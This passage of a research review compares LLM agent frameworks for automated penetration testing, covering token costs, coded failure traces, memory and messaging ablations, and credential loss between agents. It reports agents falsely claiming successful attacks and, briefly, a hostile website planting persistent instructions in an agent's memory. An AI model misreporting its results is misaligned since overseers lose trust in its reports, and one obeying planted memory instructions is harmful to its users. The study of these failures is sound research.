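| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13,900 | 32,600 | 1.54 million | 1.52 million | +1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 17,600 | 52,200 | 3.99 million | 1.69 million | +136% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12,300 | 41,500 | 0.56 million | 1.10 million | −49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11,600 | 46,300 | 0.74 million | 2.56 million | −71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20,100 | 18,900 | 3.07 million | 0.47 million | +547% |

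With DeepSeek-V3.2, the team made 2.4 times as many calls as the single agent but used almost the same number of tokens. Counting only calls would have made the team seem far more expensive.

The comparison is fairest with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the two systems solved nearly the same number of medium runs with these models (15 and 16). The team used about half as many tokens as the other system with Claude and less than a third as many with Gemini. Splitting the context can therefore save more tokens than coordination uses, at least when the agents exchange as little as CTFSOLVER's do.

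The GPT-5.2 results give a misleading picture of the single agent's efficiency. XBow-Comp ends the task after any reply without a tool call, and GPT-5.2 often stopped after about 20 rounds. With GPT-5.2, XBow-Comp succeeded in only five of 18 medium runs, compared with ten for CTFSOLVER. Its average covers only the few challenges that GPT-5.2 solved before stopping.

All of these figures exclude failed runs, in which several of CTFSOLVER's parallel workers may each use their full allowance. The overhead of a whole test could therefore be quite different from that of its successful runs.

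Low token use per call can also be a bad sign. CHYing and H-Pentest kept their calls small partly by discarding information, and they succeeded mostly on easy challenges that required little of that information. Running time alone is no better as a measure of coordination. newmapta was the slowest framework, taking nearly two and a half hours per success on medium challenges, which Peng and colleagues attribute mainly to the general agent software it runs on. VulnBot lost time by opening a new remote connection for each command and by waiting up to two minutes whenever a program stopped for input.

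### A challenge that required two discoveries

Most XBOW challenges don't test whether a team can carry a fact through a long attack, but one medium challenge comes closer because an attacker must combine two weaknesses. One lets the attacker upload a file, and the other makes the website load that file. Peng and colleagues sorted the 30 runs by how far they got.

| Furthest point reached | Runs |
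|---|---|
| Missed at least one of the weaknesses | 10 |
| Found both but did not combine them | 11 |
| Tried to combine them but failed to finish | 4 |
| Completed the attack | 5 |

The systems found everything they needed in twenty runs, but only five of those runs finished. The largest drop came between finding the weaknesses and combining them. A careless handoff could cause this, but so could a single agent failing to see the connection. XBow-Comp found both weaknesses in both of its runs but never combined them, although one agent had all the information.

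CHYing and H-Pentest each missed a weakness in every run. A better channel for sharing discoveries would not have been enough for either team on this challenge, because neither made both discoveries in any run.

CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao, SickHackShark and the two baselines each completed the attack once. Peng and colleagues regard CTFSOLVER's success as a coincidence. One worker had uploaded a file while pursuing its own idea, and another noticed the file after having trouble with the second weakness. LuaN1ao and SickHackShark succeeded more deliberately, by recording their discoveries and carrying them forward.

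Their other runs failed for different reasons. SickHackShark completed most of the attack but mistook its own test text for the flag. LuaN1ao's agents recognised that they had to combine the weaknesses, but they had misidentified the website's programming language early in the run, and the whole attack then failed. A shared record preserves wrong facts along with correct ones, and agents may trust a wrong fact more because it is in the record.

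Peng and colleagues argue that explicit records gave these two teams a stable ability to combine vulnerabilities, since the teams noted the need to do so even in failed runs. The evidence for this is thin, because the two plain baselines did just as well without such records, each with one complete attack and one near miss. The difference also disappeared with a stronger model, as all three single-agent frameworks completed the attack reliably with Claude Opus 4.6.

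### How much the faults cost

The logs show that CHYing rarely used its tool specialist and that sub-agent's planner repeated itself. It is much harder to tell how many points were lost to these faults, because the frameworks also differ in their prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules.

In addition to its coordination faults, CHYing used a fixed reconnaissance script that never searched for hidden directories, cut off its own history, and submitted false flags on nine challenges. In one of these cases, the software monitoring the agents submitted a placeholder it found in a message, although the agent had not presented it as an answer. CHYing failed 27 runs in all, and comparing its score with CTFSOLVER's cannot show how many of those failures each fault caused.

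In H-Pentest, the conflicting advisers and the early summaries could both lead an executor to drop a promising line of attack. The executor may be following a new adviser, or it may have lost the evidence that made the attack look promising.

Peng and colleagues did test the effect of another component, the knowledge base (a collection of reference material on attacks), by removing it from six frameworks and rerunning the challenges. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57. Its agents had been relying on supplied password lists and getting stuck at simple login pages, and without the lists they found the correct login details themselves. Cruiser's poor note-taking was therefore not the only cause of its low score.

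CTFSOLVER's score fell from 88 to 84 without its knowledge base, which had included a ready-made test for the exact vulnerability in one challenge. LuaN1ao's score rose from 83 to 90 without its knowledge base, which put it ahead of CTFSOLVER. The order of the two best teams therefore depends on a component unrelated to how their agents cooperate.

There was no equivalent test in which CHYing tried both plans or H-Pentest had only one adviser. David and Gervais's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of how the agents are organised, and Huang and colleagues tested additions such as shared memory and messages between agents.

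Peng and colleagues also searched the logs for reasons why some teams had scored badly. A fault found this way is easy to mistake for the cause, when a strong team may have the same fault and still succeed. They don't report how often each coordination fault occurred or how closely the people who read the logs agreed. Their diagnoses are a useful list of things to repair, but they don't establish which repair would help most.

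Tencent (2026) reported that its multi-agent system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, solved 84.0% of 1,506 tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark that involves reproducing known software flaws. Claude Code had solved 68.7% with the same model, GLM-5.1. Tencent attributes the difference to system design, security skills and workflow control, so the 15.3-point gain can't be credited to the use of several agents alone.

The choice of model can determine whether a system uses more than one agent. XBow-Comp called its second agent when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but not when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. With Opus, it solved a hard challenge that none of the 15 systems had solved in the main comparison. The main agent gave the central problem to the second agent, which started with a clean context and succeeded. Peng and colleagues attribute this success to the absence of earlier attempts from the second agent's context.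 But XBow-Comp also solved the challenge with Gemini 3.1 Pro, without calling the second agent.

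## What coded traces show about lost credentials and broken attack chains

Peng and colleagues described faults in teams' logs but did not count how often each occurred. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Gelei Deng and colleagues got such counts by reading 200 failed traces, 40 from each of five systems, and assigning causes from a fixed list.

Three of the systems divide the work among several agents: VulnBot, PentestAgent (which also looks up security documents) and Cochise (which specialises in Windows networks). AutoPT is a single agent, and PentestGPT advises a person who runs the commands. Two researchers sorted the traces independently and then settled their disagreements, but they report no measure of their initial agreement.

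They first separated capability gaps from complexity barriers. In a capability gap, the agent reasons correctly about an attack but can't carry it out, perhaps because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. In a complexity barrier, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run but still loses track of the attack.

| Group | Cause | Share of 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (42%) | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
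| Capability gap | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Complexity barrier (58%) | Context forgetting: credentials from reconnaissance are gone when exploitation begins | 18% |
| Complexity barrier | Premature commitment: the agent pursues one path and misses easier ones | 16% |
| Complexity barrier | Endless reconnaissance: the agent collects information and never acts on it | 12% |
| Complexity barrier | Multi-step chain failure: single stages succeed but the agent can't join them | 12% |

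The shares add up to 100%, so each trace has only one coded cause. This makes the line between context forgetting and chain failure uncertain, because an agent that forgets a password may also fail to connect two stages of an attack. Deng and colleagues write that the other complexity barriers cascade into chain failures. The combined figure of 30%, or 60 traces, is probably more reliable than either share alone.

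### Short web tasks and a five-host network

The XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps, and 68% of the failures on them were capability gaps. Attacks on GOAD, the practice network of five Windows servers, take five to ten steps across several machines, and 79% of the failures there were complexity barriers. An agent that finds a password on a small website can often use it in the next step, but on GOAD it may not need the password until it reaches another machine.

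The overall split of 42% to 58% depends on how many traces came from each benchmark. XBOW has 85% of the targets, but if 68% of its failures were capability gaps, it supplied at most 62% of the traces, because a larger share would raise the overall figure for capability gaps above 42%. The sample therefore includes a larger share of failures from the longer tasks than the number of targets would suggest. A sample with more web challenges would have shown less forgetting.

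Deng and colleagues say that better tools resolve capability gaps, but their evidence is weaker than the 68% figure suggests. When they gave PentestGPT the missing tool documentation, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, so it solved only about 15% of the challenges it had previously failed. More tools might have recovered others, but the 68% figure describes how the runs failed and isn't an estimate of how many a better toolset would save.

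### Forgetting inside an agent and loss between agents

If AutoPT finds a password during reconnaissance but no longer has it during exploitation, the loss occurred within a single agent. VulnBot uses one agent for reconnaissance and another for exploitation, so the same label for a lost password could describe a handoff loss.

To tell these apart, an auditor has to find out where the password was when the login failed:

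| Where the password was | What went wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own context, among a lot of other text | The agent overlooked it | A shorter context, or a reminder next to the task |
| In text that the framework had cut from the agent's context | The agent forgot it | A record outside the context |
| Only in another agent's context | Handoff loss | A fuller report or task description |
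| In a shared file that the agent never opened | The agent didn't look it up | Software that adds the password to the agent's input |

Splitting the work among agents can reduce the first two problems, but it introduces the third. A study that labels all four "context forgetting" can't show whether splitting the work helps or hurts overall.

Deng and colleagues isolated the first problem in one experiment. They wrote 50 tasks based on GOAD, such as finding a service account's password in earlier tool output and trying to log in with it. They then added realistic scanner output and session history until the input filled between 10% and 90% of the model's context window. The models answered more than 90% of the tasks correctly when the window was up to 40% full. Accuracy fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full.

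In 42% of the errors beyond the 40% mark, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in its context, and in another 31% it invented tool output. The system had only one agent and the framework had cut nothing from the context, so a model can fail to use a password that is still in its input. But the three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from 2024, and newer ones may handle fuller contexts better.

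The 18% figure for context forgetting can't be read as a rate of handoff loss, because Deng and colleagues don't break down the causes by system or architecture. Of the 200 traces, 120 came from systems with several agents. Those systems could account for anywhere from none to all of the 36 forgetting traces, so their rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Even in those systems, the agent that lost a password may be the one that found it, so the loss didn't have to involve a handoff.

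### A repair with difficulty estimates and external memory

In Deng and colleagues' view, the complexity barriers have a common root, which is that agents can't tell how hard a task is while they are working on it. An agent that doesn't know whether a path needs three steps or thirty can't decide when to give up, and one that doesn't track how full its context is can't tell when it will start to forget. To address this, they built PentestGPT v2, a single agent that arranges its possible lines of attack as the branches of a tree and calculates a difficulty index for each:

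D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence, where a working password scores 1 and a guess scores 0.3. C is the fraction of the context already used, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch. The agent does more reconnaissance if D is above 0.6 and tries to exploit what it has found if D is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the model decides for itself. The agent drops a branch if D stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

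Suppose the agent in the office-network example has the file server's password. With few steps left (H = 0.2), a verified password (E = 1), a context that is 30% full and no attempts yet (S = 0.5), the index D is 0.22, so the agent goes ahead. If it waits until after 02:00, every login will fail and S will drop towards 0, but D will rise only to about 0.32.

Unless the failures lower the evidence score E from 1, the index can't exceed 0.7 and the agent never drops the branch. Each failure does lower a separate score that influences which branch the agent tries next, so the agent won't necessarily get stuck. But the index has no term for a password that used to work.

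The second part of the repair is a database outside the context. It stores hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a timestamp and a link to the step that produced it. Before each step, software builds a new context from the path so far, the stored facts about the current target and short summaries of other branches. When the agent finds a new credential, the software also re-evaluates dropped branches that needed one.

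In the office-network example, this database would keep the account, the password, the open session and the connection through JUMP-01. But none of its five entry types covers scope limits, and an entry's timestamp records when the agent found the password, not when the password will stop working.

Deng and colleagues measured the parts by adding them one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

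| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Hack The Box and VulnHub machines taken over | GOAD hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With the tool layer added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty estimates and tree search added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| With external memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The tools made no difference on GOAD, while planning and memory added one host each. This agrees with the coded traces. The full system took over the same four hosts in all three of its trials, but one host is still a small gain to draw conclusions from. Memory also raised the XBOW score by eight points, on tasks that are rarely long enough for an agent to forget much, so some of its benefit may come from giving the model a shorter and tidier input at every step. Memory was added last, so the experiment can't show what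 it would have done without the tree search.

The database belongs to one agent, so the ablation shows that it helps prevent forgetting. A team could use a similar database, but the agents would also have to agree on who writes to it and which entry is right when two conflict.

It can be hard to assign a failure to a single cause. On a difficult Hack The Box machine, PentestGPT obtained scrambled copies of the passwords and tried 47 times to recover the originals. It never went back to examine their format, which pointed to another way in. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to a degraded context, but PentestGPT v2 got past the same point partly because its tool layer retrieved a relevant reference document. The original failure could count as forgetting, premature commitment or missing knowledge.

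The rule for dropping branches can also make the system abandon a correct lead. PentestGPT v2 failed to take over only one machine. On that machine, it found the right service, tried three times to attack the service's undocumented protocol, and then dropped the branch.

### Whether role separation only compensates for weak models

Deng and colleagues argue that separate reconnaissance and exploitation agents were a workaround for models that followed instructions poorly. Newer models can follow long instructions with many parts, so they see less reason to split the work between agents. Their evidence is that the five systems' XBOW scores were closer together with a better model, ranging from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5.

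The gap between the best and worst system shrank from 12 points to nine. As a fraction of the worst score, it fell from 44% to 22.5%, but much of that fall is because the worst score rose. The gap also reflects differences in tools and reference material, so it doesn't measure role separation directly.

Comparing the systems by type gives different results. The table omits Cochise, which Deng and colleagues left out of their later tests.

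| Model | PentestGPT | AutoPT | PentestAgent | VulnBot | Average lead of the two multi-agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 28% | 34% | 39% | 9 points |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 40% | 49% | 45% | 6 points |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 53% | 50% | 61% | 56% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 54% | 51% | 60% | 58% | 6.5 points |

PentestAgent and VulnBot kept a lead of six or seven points with models newer than GPT-4o. If their design only made up for weak models, the lead should have continued to shrink.

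The ablation supports Deng and colleagues better than the narrowing range does. With GPT-5.2, the plain agent, which had no roles or special tools, solved 54% of the XBOW challenges, seven percentage points behind PentestAgent and two behind VulnBot. It compromised one fewer machine than each of them on the middle benchmark and the same number of GOAD hosts. Together, the multiple agents, documents and prompts in PentestAgent and VulnBot gave them at most a small advantage over a simple loop around a strong model.

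A stronger model helped much less with attacks that cross several hosts. With GPT-5, the four general-purpose systems each took over one GOAD host, and Cochise took over two. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the older systems still took over only two of the five hosts. These systems gained a foothold but then failed to move on to other machines.

PentestGPT v2's results on four hosts show that one agent with an external record can carry credentials across a network. The older systems used their own tools and lacked that record, so the comparison doesn't show that a team with the same record would do worse. A run of PentestGPT v2 on GOAD cost $28.50 and took about three hours, compared with $0.18 and three minutes for an XBOW challenge, so the tasks that best reveal lost credentials are expensive to repeat.

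### How a false completion closes a line of work

Deng and colleagues started with failed runs. Yu and colleagues also checked the runs that the systems had reported as successes, and rejected 63 of 132 (48%). Their 20 tasks each involve one publicly known vulnerability on one target, with a definite goal such as reading a particular file. They tested PentestGPT, the puzzle-solving agent EnIGMA, and a third system, also called PentestAgent but different from the one in Deng and colleagues' study. Each system attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1.

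The audit counted a claimed success only if the trace contained the required evidence and the system had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. A client might be less strict about the method, since an unexpected way in is still worth reporting, but wouldn't accept the rejected claims that were guesses.

In a team, a false claim of this kind can do more harm than a report of failure. Suppose the exploitation agent in the office-network example sees an error page at 01:00 but reports that it has logged in to FS-02. The manager marks the task complete and sends another agent to search the server's files. That agent has no session, so it reports that it found nothing. Nobody tries the password again before 02:00, and the final report wrongly states that the team accessed FS-02.

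If the agent had reported a failure, the manager could have ordered another attempt, which was often worthwhile in these tests. The third system, with GPT-5.1, succeeded in 32% of its runs but solved 50% of the tasks at least once in three tries. A manager that accepted every claim of success would have closed 63 of the 291 failed runs, about 22%, without a second try.

This is an inference, because none of the three systems has a manager that assigns work to specialists. The study measures how often agents make false claims, but the damage those claims would do in a team would depend on how the manager checks them.

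False beliefs about success were more common within runs than in final reports. The auditors found that the system had mistaken weak evidence for success in 49.8% of the failed runs, or about 145. At most 63 of these ended with a false claim of completion, so at least 82 did not. In one run, PentestGPT received a server error and then acted as if it could already run commands on the target. In a team, agents would pass beliefs like this to one another before a check on the final report could catch them.

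Yu and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, having a check outside the agent's own loop decide whether a task is complete. Code would first look for the required evidence in the raw output, and a language model would help only where the evidence was ambiguous. If the check failed, the system would save that result so that later steps didn't build on a false success.

### Repeated mistakes within and between runs

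Yu and colleagues assigned one or more of nine causes to each failed run. Two people labelled every run, and a third helped settle disagreements. The last column gives Cohen's kappa for each cause on a first sample of 60 runs.

| Cause | Share of 291 failures | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not construct a working exploit | 80.8% | 0.59 |
| Repeated a mistake within the run | 66.7% | 0.70 |
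| Assumed that missing tools or files were available | 56.4% | 0.57 |
| Drifted away from the relevant attack | 56.0% | 0.83 |
| Mistook weak evidence for success | 49.8% | 0.64 |
| Linked the vulnerability to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% | 0.90 |
| Misused a tool | 39.9% | 0.73 |
| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run | 35.7% | 0.77 |
| Got partway but could not produce the final evidence | 7.9% | 0.65 |

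The average failed run had more than four causes, so Deng and colleagues' system of assigning one cause to each run seems too simple. The percentages from the two studies also aren't comparable, because a cause that appears in 66.7% of failures here might be the main cause of far fewer.

Repeating a mistake within a run is the cause closest to forgetting. Yu and colleagues define it as a failure to retain what the system learned from an earlier error. In their example, EnIGMA tried to edit a script, received a warning not to repeat the same edit, and later repeated it. The warning may still have been available to EnIGMA but overlooked.

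A better model didn't always reduce repeated mistakes. With GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 76% to 39% for PentestAgent and from 85% to 65% for EnIGMA, but rose from 52% to 82% for PentestGPT, whose task tree is meant to keep the work on course.

Yu and colleagues also report that agents repeated mistakes in 75% of the runs that drifted away from the attack and in about 56% of those that didn't. They describe this link as particularly strong, but it seems modest.

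Mistakes repeated across runs are closer to a handoff problem. The three runs of each task were independent, so the agent started each run without what it had learned in earlier ones. In one case, EnIGMA attacked the same wrong page of a website in its second and third runs. A new specialist is in much the same position if its manager tells it nothing about previous attempts.

The 35.7% may understate how often this happens, because a first run has no earlier mistakes to repeat. If the annotators applied the label only to second and third runs, roughly half of the failed runs in that group received it.

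With GPT-5.1, PentestGPT and PentestAgent completed on average about 42% of the necessary stages in the runs they failed. A short record of what had worked and what hadn't could have let the next attempt build on that work instead of starting again.

The systems had little chance to lose a credential in these tasks, however. No task required a system to carry a password from one machine to another. Yu and colleagues also recorded the phase in which each run got stuck, and only 15.8% got stuck while obtaining a login, a session or some other precondition. Many of those systems may never have had the credential.

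Unlike Deng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues break down the causes by system. But none of their three systems uses a team of managers and specialists, so neither study gives a rate of handoff loss or compares such losses between architectures.

### Credentials that survive with the wrong details

An agent can receive a password intact from another agent and still be unable to use it. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers found that agents often rely on outdated information or attach information to the wrong machine, account, route or session. They trace most failures in moving between machines to outdated information about the network, including old credentials and routes that no longer work.

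In the office-network example, a summary might wrongly list the mail server as the target for the svc-backup password. The exploitation agent has a password, an account and a target, so it has no obvious reason to request more information. It tries the login, the server refuses it, and the agent reports that the password is invalid. If the summary had left out the target, the agent would at least have been able to detect that something was missing. Under the simple model used earlier, in which a fact either survives a handoff or doesn't, this password would count as having survived.

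Copying information to several agents makes it harder to correct once it is outdated. If three agents each have a password in their own context and one learns that it has changed, the other two still have the old version. An agent working alone has to notice the change only once, although it may later overlook the correction.

The reviewers recommend that an agent have a short record for any credential it finds in a file, a running process or a log before it tries to use it. Applied to the example, the record might look like this:

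| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where the credential came from | Backup script on workstation WS-11 |
| Who owns it | Service account svc-backup |
| Where the agent may try it | FS-02 only |
| When it expires | 02:00 |
| How the agent may check it | One login, with no changes to files |

The third field also protects the payroll server. A list of permitted targets is safer than a warning about forbidden ones because software can refuse any login the list doesn't cover. If a summary omits the list, the software can refuse every login until someone restores it, whereas a receiver who never gets the warning sees no restriction.

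The record doesn't include the route through JUMP-01 or the two refused logins, which the next agent would also need. It requires facts that an agent may not be able to discover, such as when a password will change. A backup script doesn't normally include that time, so the client would have to supply it or the agent would have to mark it as unknown.

According to Markovic, the reviewers found that agents pass their errors on to the tools and agents they work with, and like Yu and colleagues, they want something other than the acting model to judge whether an action succeeded. Their conclusions combine studies with different tasks and definitions of failure, so they indicate which problems recur but not how often each occurs. The problems also don't affect every system equally. The review cites Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in most of the multi-host networks where its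 creators tested it.

External records can also carry malicious instructions. One study in the review found that a hostile website can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they persist into later sessions and affect the agent's behaviour on other sites. A shared database could spread such instructions to every agent that reads it. Recording the source of each entry would help here too, because agents could then treat text copied from a target differently from the client's instructions.

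## Experiments that repair memory and communication

A trace can show that an agent lacked a password when its attack failed, but not whether the attack would have worked with it. To find out, researchers have to restore the information and run the test again. If the model, tools, targets and budget stay the same and the results improve, losing the information caused at least some of the earlier failures. Researchers can also remove a memory or a message channel from a working system and check whether the results get worse.

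A repair that makes no difference is harder to interpret. In the office-network example, the exploitation agent lacks both the account name and the route through JUMP-01. If an experimenter restores only the route, the login still fails because the account name is still missing. Losing the route then looks harmless, even though that loss alone would have stopped the attack.

A shared store may also fail to help because agents don't read what their partners write in it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a study outside penetration testing, tested agents that depended on information from a partner. With a shared store, agents running on GPT-6 Astra succeeded together in 49 of 50 trials. With private stores, they wrote just as often but never succeeded together. Joint success fell to 1 of 50 when the researchers kept the store shared and removed only the instruction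 to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but almost none looked again after its partner had written something.

Adding a memory component could improve an agent's performance even if the agent had not lost any information. The component often replaces a long history with a short, tidy record, and it may add calls to the model. Either change could help on its own. A strict test would compare the memory with an equally short record that omits the facts the agent is thought to have lost, but none of the penetration-testing experiments discussed here did this.

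### Adding memory and messages

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing handoff loss directly. They took three systems whose modules pass work to one another (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) and added one component at a time. The global memory component keeps earlier results available in later phases. The messaging component passes each module's output to the next in structured form, so that reconnaissance results reach the module that plans the exploit. For comparison, they also added adaptive planning, which lets the system revise its plan after a failure. All the modules used GPT-4, and the 14 practice machines contained 204 subtasks.

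| System | Subtasks completed, unmodified | With global memory | With messaging | With adaptive planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 38.2% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | 56.3% | 63.9% | 72.4% |

Adding memory improved AutoAttacker and PentestGPT by 12 to 14 points but PenHeal by only 4, because PenHeal already kept a persistent plan and repeated itself less. Messaging helped all three systems by a similar proportion, recovering 21% of the subtasks that AutoAttacker had failed, 28% of PentestGPT's and 25% of PenHeal's. A system that remembers its own work well can therefore still lose information between modules.

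Adaptive planning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal more than memory or messaging did. In these two systems, poor use of information seems to have caused more failures than missing information did.

A single GPT-4 agent completed 72.7% of the subtasks, slightly more than the best repaired system. However, this comparison relies on baselines that conflict with Huang and colleagues' results by phase. The single agent's 72.7% is the unweighted average of its scores in seven phases. The same calculation for the unmodified systems gives 46% for AutoAttacker, 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal, far above the baselines in the table. By that measure, PenHeal matched the single agent without repair.

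The phase results also leave little room for gains as large as the published ones. PentestGPT had already completed every subtask in reconnaissance, web attacks and attacks on Windows directories, and it completed none that required intercepting live traffic. If messaging didn't help with interception, it could add at most 17.1 points, from the three remaining phases. The published gain is 16.2 points, so messaging would have had to fix almost every failure in those phases. Huang and colleagues report the gains only as totals, so readers can't check which phases improved. All six results for memory and messaging are positive, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size.

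Messaging outperformed memory in all three systems, but this may depend on how the agents work together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested two agents working in parallel on general computer tasks, and replaced their shared record with direct messages. With GPT-6 Astra, the pair worked 1.54 times as fast as one agent when they had the shared record and 1.09 times as fast when they had messages. With Claude Opus 5.5, the speedup fell from 2.02 to 1.03. When each agent's current status was hidden from the other instead, the pair became slower than one agent. Modules that work in a fixed order mostly need the previous module's output, while parallel agents need to know what the others are doing at that moment.

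### Handing the whole job to a fresh agent

Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues presented CHAP in *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* at a workshop in February 2026. They modelled the system on shift work, with each agent handing over the entire test rather than the single result that a message between modules usually carries. An agent can end its shift at a natural stopping point, and software ends the shift once the context exceeds 30,000 tokens. Another agent then compresses the session into a structured note, and a successor starts with a context that is empty except for that note.

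The note records the agent's current position, a map of the network, open sessions, the approaches and exploits it has tried, and the parts of the target it has explored. In the office-network example, such a note would probably include the route through JUMP-01 and the two refused logins, which the one-line summary omitted. The list doesn't include expiry times, so the 02:00 password change might still be lost. Scope limits are less likely to be lost, because each successor receives the original instructions in full.

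Each successor also receives all the earlier notes, so a fact in the first note reaches the fourth agent without passing through two more summaries. In Liu's text-game experiments, basing each note on the previous one caused most of the loss. CHAP avoids this, but the notes accumulate with each handoff.

Vangeli and colleagues tested CHAP on 11 AutoPenBench challenges, using GPT-5.1 Codex mini throughout. They ran each challenge twice with the relay and twice without it, using otherwise identical agents.

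| Result | Without relay | With relay |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Challenges solved at least once | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost of a failed attempt | $1.31 | $0.86 |
| Average steps per attempt | 176 | 177 |

The two extra successes could easily be luck. The 32% cost saving is more convincing because its cause is clear. Both versions took almost the same number of steps, but an agent without the relay had to reread a longer history at each step. The total cost per success was $3.74 without the relay and $1.90 with it, though the two extra successes account for part of that difference.

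Successful attempts took more steps with the relay, averaging 102 compared with 82 without it. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in the handoff, since the successor must reorient itself before making progress. Successful attempts with the relay averaged one handoff each, so a handoff would add about 20 steps. But the two versions solved partly different challenges, so some of the extra steps may reflect harder targets.

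The experiment gives little support for the idea that a good note helps an agent keep a long attack going. Vangeli and colleagues changed two challenges so that an agent had to discover a password before it could exploit the main vulnerability. The agent without the relay solved one of them, and the agent with the relay solved neither.

CHAP may also have triggered handoffs before there was much to repair. The relay began when only 7.5% of the model's 400,000-token context was full, a low threshold that Vangeli and colleagues chose so that handoffs would occur on every challenge. They didn't compare their structured note with an ordinary summary, so the saving can't be credited to the note's contents.

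### Removing the record or the reviewer

MazeRunner keeps its record outside every agent's context, in a database that the developers call a cache. One part lists the tasks, their states and their dependencies. The other lists clues, such as a password or a file path, and links each clue to the task that produced it and the tasks that might use it. Besides the test without the Reviewer, described earlier, Li and colleagues ran one without this cache.

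| Version | Subtasks completed on five machines | Tokens used, compared with the full system | Tokens per completed subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.5% | – | – |
| Without the cache | 58.8% | about 27% more | about 1.6 times as many |
| Without the Reviewer | 51.5% | over 80% more | at least 2.6 times as many |

Without the cache, agents lost earlier discoveries as their contexts filled up, which caused failures and led them to explore the same parts of the target again. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports a similar benefit from adding memory to PentestGPT v2.

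The Reviewer may have mattered more partly because bad planning is more common than forgetting. Li and colleagues studied 56 runs by MazeRunner, Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 that failed to gain full control of a machine. Agents forgot clues in ten of these runs and made planning errors in 29. In a planning error, the agent has enough information but pursues the wrong attack, so a better record wouldn't help.

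The Reviewer also recovers some lost information by reading the full trace of a failed task and looking for usernames, file paths or settings that the Executor overlooked. Removing the Reviewer therefore removes both information and advice, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Recording task results without reviewing them can make a mistake more damaging. Suppose the Executor tries to log in to the file server FS-02 without going through JUMP-01, and the connection fails. If the system records the login task as failed, its software blocks every task that depends on that login. The Reviewer has to decide whether the whole approach was wrong, the Executor made a mistake, or a precondition was missing. If it recognises that the route was missing, the Strategist can add a task to find one, and the system can keep pursuing the file server.

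The percentages correspond to 50 of 68 subtasks completed by the full system, 40 without the cache and 35 without the Reviewer, so the two removals differ by only five subtasks. The difference in token use is larger and is better evidence that the Reviewer stopped unproductive work. As noted earlier, the choice of machines also favours the full system.

*APT-Agent* (2026) reports the reverse order. The full system succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 46 without the module that prevents redundant actions and 50 without the module that corrects faulty exploit attempts. The correcting module has a narrower job than MazeRunner's Reviewer. In those runs, the model invented 16 of its 53 calls to an exploit library, and the module repaired ten of the invented calls. How much a separate checking role helps probably depends on whether it fixes a faulty command or reconsiders the whole attack.

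The APT-Agent team also removed both modules at once, which left 38 successes. The separate losses of 13 and 9 add up to 22, close to the combined loss of 21, so the two modules seem to prevent different failures. Li and colleagues didn't remove the cache and the Reviewer together, so the overlap between those two is unknown.

Stronger models may need less of this support. Li and colleagues observed that Kimi K3, a recent model, could sometimes do without elaborate external planning by continually adapting to the target's responses. But it often needed a large and unpredictable number of tokens to succeed, so a record and a reviewer could still help control token use.

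### Recorded network state and higher-level actions

On a network of many machines, an agent has more to remember and more ways to use what it remembers. In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer, Lucas and colleagues built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 hosts to test this. In their system, a language model plans the attack by requesting five kinds of higher-level task: scanning, moving to another host, gaining more privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Conventional software, not another language model, carries out each task.

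The planner and this software share three services. One records the hosts, services and vulnerabilities found so far. Another uses that record to work out possible attack paths. The third maintains connections to hosts the system has already taken over. The planner queries the record as needed, so it doesn't have to keep the whole history in its context.

With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks. The strongest baseline, a single agent that wrote its own commands, did so in three. Each system had five attempts per network, each limited to 75 minutes. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

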